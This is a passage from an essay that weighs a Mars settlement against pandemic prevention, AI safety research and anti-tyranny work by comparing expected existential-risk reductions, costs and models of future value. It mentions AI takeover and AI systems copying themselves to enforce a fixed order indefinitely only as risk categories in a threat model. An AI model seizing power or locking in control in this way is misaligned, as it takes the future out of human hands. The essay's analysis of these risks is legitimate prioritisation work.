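| Refuges on Earth would save somebody in half of the pandemics the settlement escapes | 0.14 |
| Survival share of 85% for pandemics | 0.34 |
| 3% risk of tyranny, with a survival share of 45% | 0.34 |
| Survival share of 20% for AI | 0.38 |
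| Success certain | 1.18 |

Settlement needs only a 29% chance of success, or one survival share at the top of its range, to overtake the pandemic work. To overtake the AI work, it would need about an 85% chance of success, which nothing in the evidence supports. Even if the settlement is ready in year 50 and every other input is at the favourable end of its range, it averts only about 0.77 points of risk. With those other inputs at the unfavourable end, it adds a net 0.08 points.

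The ranking depends just as much on what direct work achieves. If direct work cuts the pandemic risk by less than 7%, or the AI risk by less than 2.3%, the settlement averts more risk than that work does.

A much lower estimate of pandemic risk also changes the order. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01%, cutting pandemic risk by 10% averts 0.001 percentage points of risk, while the settlement still averts 0.06 points of risk from AI and tyranny. Someone who trusted the superforecasters on pandemics and Ord on AI should rank settlement above pandemic prevention, at least before counting costs. If the superforecasters are right about AI too, the settlement averts only about 0.01 points, and nearly all of that comes from the guess about tyranny.

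### Dividing by cost

At $1 trillion to $10 trillion, a settlement that averts 0.23 points averts between 0.02 and 0.23 points per trillion dollars.

A settlement is not always worse value than pandemic prevention. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme for the world's health systems would cost $250 billion and cut the extinction risk from pandemics by 1%. If that risk is 3.3%, as Ord estimates, the programme would reduce it by 0.13 percentage points per trillion dollars. A settlement would be better value if it cost less than about $1.7 trillion, or $1.1 trillion if refuges on Earth would save somebody in half of the pandemics the settlement escapes. However, most of the benefit of a general health programme is protection against ordinary disease.

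In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe a more targeted package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to detect unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, with a best guess of 0.5.

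They defend the 0.1 with a thought experiment. Across a huge number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours, the package only has to prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. This makes the estimate sound modest, but it is still a judgement about how well the measures would work.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. More than a quarter of the risk they count comes from nuclear war, which humanity would probably survive. If the package reduced all the risks in proportion, existential risk would fall by about 0.07 to 0.36 points, or 0.18 to 0.9 points per trillion dollars. Only a very cheap settlement could match the low end of that range.

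Work on AI has a much larger advantage. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and Ord's figure implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade. To match a $1 trillion settlement per dollar, the $10 billion would have to remove 1/440 of that risk. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. If he was too optimistic by a factor of 100, and 1,000 researchers cost $1 million each per year, including their computers, their work would still avert 10 percentage points of risk per trillion dollars, over 40 times as much as the settlement.

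Accounting for cost also strengthens the case for work to prevent tyranny, which looked weak without it. If $100 million removed one part in 44,000 of a 1% risk, it would be as cost-effective as the $1 trillion settlement. But some of this work could make a power grab more likely, in which case its low cost wouldn't help.

| Work | Cost | Averts (points) | Per $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient settlement | $1–10 trillion | 0.23 | 0.02–0.23 |
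| Health systems worldwide | $250 billion | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI | $400 billion | 0.07–0.36 | 0.18–0.9 |
| Alignment research at a hundredth of McAleese's rate | $1 billion a year | 0.01 a year | 10 |

The best case for settlement here is Lankhof's point that people may go to Mars anyway, in which case a donor could pay only for what companies and governments would neglect. If $10 billion spent this way raised the chance of success by one percentage point, it would avert 0.012 points of risk, or 1.2 per trillion dollars, which is more than anything in the table except AI research. That would require the donor's money to be five times as effective as the average dollar in a $1 trillion programme.

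These rates also apply only to the next few billion dollars. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply, because each safeguard reduces the value of the others. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research halves the first chance and early detection halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point. Settlement and pandemic work make each other less useful in the same way. If direct work halved the pandemic risk, the settlement would avert 0.14 points instead of 0.23.

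### What survival is worth

The sum so far compares percentage points with each other, which is enough for a ranking. Deciding whether any of this work beats malaria nets also requires a value for each point. Thorstad's simple model in *High risk, low reward* gives every century the same value v and extinction risk r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

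V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, to (1 − f)r, and leave later centuries alone. Every term in the series contains the first century's chance of survival, which rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r. The new total is v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r. Subtracting the old one gives

v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it was 20% or 2%. When the risk is high, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century.

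Reducing risk by one percentage point is worth less when the world is more dangerous. By the same method, the reduction is worth 0.01v/r, which is a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20% and five centuries' value if it is 0.2%. Thorstad concludes that people who are pessimistic about existential risk should value reducing it less, unless they expect the danger to pass.

Settling space could change this by making later centuries more valuable. If people spread in every direction at a constant speed, the amount of settled space grows with the cube of time. Thorstad calculates that a 10% cut in a 20% risk would then be worth about 60 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. He warns against relying on this because demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to begin soon. A more valuable future makes each percentage point of survival worth more, whichever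 risk is reduced to gain it, so the ranking stays the same.

The other way to rescue a high value is the time of perils. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level, r₁. A humanity that reaches safety has a future worth V_safe = v(1 − r₁)/r₁. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe.

The first part is the extra value during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than f centuries. In the second part, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach the safe future.

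The earlier figure of 16 centuries assumes a risk of 20% for two centuries, a later risk of 0.1% and a cut of 10%. It is the sum of two terms, 0.1 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.036 centuries and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 15.98 centuries. The total agrees with Thorstad's table. The text of his draft gives 160, but that is the table's figure for a later risk of 0.01%.

If the danger lasts for 20 centuries instead of two, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces it for a weekend, so it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving until Monday. The second faces it for a year and will almost certainly die anyway, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

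### Whether settlement could end the danger

To end the time of perils in this model, settlement would have to cut the risk from about 20% per century to about 0.1%. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because settlement would protect best against natural disasters and perhaps climate change, which make up less than 1% of Ord's total.

The illustrative figures support him, even though they are more favorable to settlement than he is. A settlement that existed for a century would lower the risk by about 2.4 percentage points, from 16.7% to 14.3%. If it escaped every pandemic, tyranny and natural disaster but no AI catastrophes, the 10% risk from AI would remain, which is a hundred times the level needed.

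Settlements around many stars might do better, but Thorstad thinks they are many millennia away. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 20 centuries, so something else would have to lower the risk first.

Thorstad does not find the other candidates convincing either. Uniting the world under one government would give that government more reason to care about global risks. But several countries already contain at least 5% of humanity, so a world government would have at most 20 times as many people at stake as they do. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that rich societies will eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner models consumption as the source of danger, when the worst dangers come from new technology.

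Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that a safe and very powerful AI system could manage all the other risks. If it could, AI safety work would both remove the largest danger and end the time of perils, which would strengthen its lead over settlement. If safe AI left the other risks in place, the settlement would at least face mostly dangers it could survive.

Even a settlement that cannot end the danger would keep protecting people in later centuries, while a safety programme might have to start again. A calculation for a single century leaves out this advantage. Suppose each dangerous century carries Ord's risks, with the assumed risk of tyranny included in his total, and a settlement has a 20% chance of being ready after the first century. The table compares how much the settlement and a 10% cut in this century's AI risk would each add to the chance of reaching safety.

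| Length of the time of perils | 10% cut in AI risk this century | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.0 points | 0 |
| 2 centuries | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 3 centuries | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 5 centuries | 0.48 | 0.96 |

If the danger lasts three centuries, settlement and AI safety work are about equal, and if it lasts five, settlement is twice as good before costs. This is an argument for settlement, but it rests on the assumptions that nobody would build one later without our help and that the benefits of AI safety work disappear after a century. If the 10% cut lasted all five centuries, it would be worth about 2.5 points.

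### Settling sooner for its own sake

Some people want to settle space quickly because stars are burning fuel that a civilisation could use, which is a separate reason from insurance. Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, estimates that every century of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 5 × 10⁴⁶ potential human lifetimes. He assumes that an advanced civilisation could use a tenth of the available energy for computing, and that simulating a person would take about 10²³ bits. Bostrom's estimate for ordinary biological humans was over ten trillion potential lives lost per second of delay.

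Bostrom still puts safety ahead of speed, even though numbers like these seem to make speed matter most. One percent of a billion-year future is ten million years, and he concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify an even longer delay.

On this scale, the 0.23 points of risk that the settlement averts are worth as much as avoiding 2.3 million years of delay. Bringing the settlement forward by 50 years avoids only 50. So even for someone who cares about filling the galaxy, nearly all the value of an early Mars settlement comes from insurance. Ćirković reasonably adds that civilisations confined to a small region are more likely to die out, so delay does more harm than his estimate suggests. The calculation already counts this harm as part of the insurance benefit.

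Greaves and Tarsney are more cautious about prioritizing the probability of space settlement over its speed, because a late start leaves fewer galaxies within reach. But a century's delay would be as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in extinction risk only if 1% of the reachable galaxies became unreachable in that century. Galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, so the actual loss must be far smaller.

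Their worry that humanity might choose to stay on Earth is more important. They suggest that this could count as an existential catastrophe, since humanity would achieve only a tiny fraction of what it could have. If there were a 5% chance of this, and better space laws cut it by a tenth, the gain would be half a percentage point, about twice the settlement's insurance value. Those laws would not require anyone to live on Mars this century.

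### If only people now alive count

The ranking changes when the calculation excludes future generations. Shulman and Thornley ask what governments should do for their present citizens, using the methods governments already apply to road safety. They take Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, they use his 5% chance of a full-scale war this century instead of the 0.1% chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. This moves nuclear war above engineered pandemics, because a war that kills billions is terrible for people alive now even if humanity recovers.

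Together these risks come to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. If a catastrophe kills five of every nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years. Cutting the ten-year risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, and about $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive.

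The $400 billion package is therefore worth its cost even if we count only the benefits to Americans alive today. It costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. If it prevented the same share of deaths worldwide, it would save five million lives, at $80,000 each.

A settlement fails this test badly. If it held a million people and had a 0.24% chance of outlasting a catastrophe on Earth, it would save 2,400 lives on average. If the settlement cost $1 trillion, that would be more than $400 million per life saved. Most of the settlers would not have been born yet, so they would not count under this test.

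Bostrom noticed one exception. If medicine could keep people alive long enough to enjoy the wealth of a settled galaxy, people alive today would have a selfish reason to want settlement soon. But a small, struggling colony on Mars would give them very little of that wealth, and an AI catastrophe would prevent them from ever enjoying it.

Voters may still be willing to pay something for humanity's survival after their own deaths. Shulman and Thornley think governments should count this willingness, with refuges as their main example. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion a year. That could pay for large refuges on Earth, but paying for a $1 trillion settlement would take about 600 years.

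Counting deaths is a poor way to measure the harm of permanent tyranny, because a dictatorship that kept everyone alive would score well even if its people were miserable.

### If the quality of the future counts too

Forethought objects to making survival the only criterion, because some decisions could make the whole future better or worse without ending it. It divides the value of an action into two parts:

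gain = (Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀).

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x means "with the action" and 0 means "without it". The first part of the formula is the benefit of raising P. The second, which the calculations so far have left out, is the benefit of raising K.

Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity avoids catastrophe, which it has an 83.3% chance of doing. A settlement programme that raises this chance by 0.23 percentage points has an insurance value of 0.23. If the programme also sets off a land grab that makes the future 1% worse, it loses 0.84 and does more harm than good. Even making the future just over a quarter of one percent worse would cancel the insurance value. A settlement with unusually good laws, however, could be worth several times its insurance value. The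 rules governing settlement could therefore matter more than when it happens, which supports the usual ranking of space governance above settlement.

Authoritarianism also becomes more important. A mildly authoritarian world order that never ends and makes the future 20% worse may not be drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. But if it has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is 1%, the same as from the 1% risk of permanent tyranny assumed earlier. Counting both would double the value of preventing authoritarian rule. The 5% is invented. Forethought gives no figure for authoritarianism alone, but it thinks some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

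Someone could still defend survival as the only goal by arguing that almost every future is either close to worthless or close to ideal. Perhaps any good enough civilisation will keep improving until it gets nearly everything right. Forethought answers that a permanent dictator might know what was right and not care. Groups with different values might also divide space between them, so that part of the future goes well and part badly.

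Another defence is that empires fall and values change, so perhaps only extinction would still matter in a million years. Forethought replies that AI systems could copy themselves exactly and enforce the same constitution indefinitely. A division of space between rival groups could also last.

Accepting this second defence changes the ranking. If all that matters is the survival of some civilisation that began with humans, an AI takeover is not a loss, because the AI systems would carry on. Tyranny would not count either. Engineered pandemics would then rank first, and the settlement would avert 0.16 points, about half as much as a 10% cut in pandemic risk.
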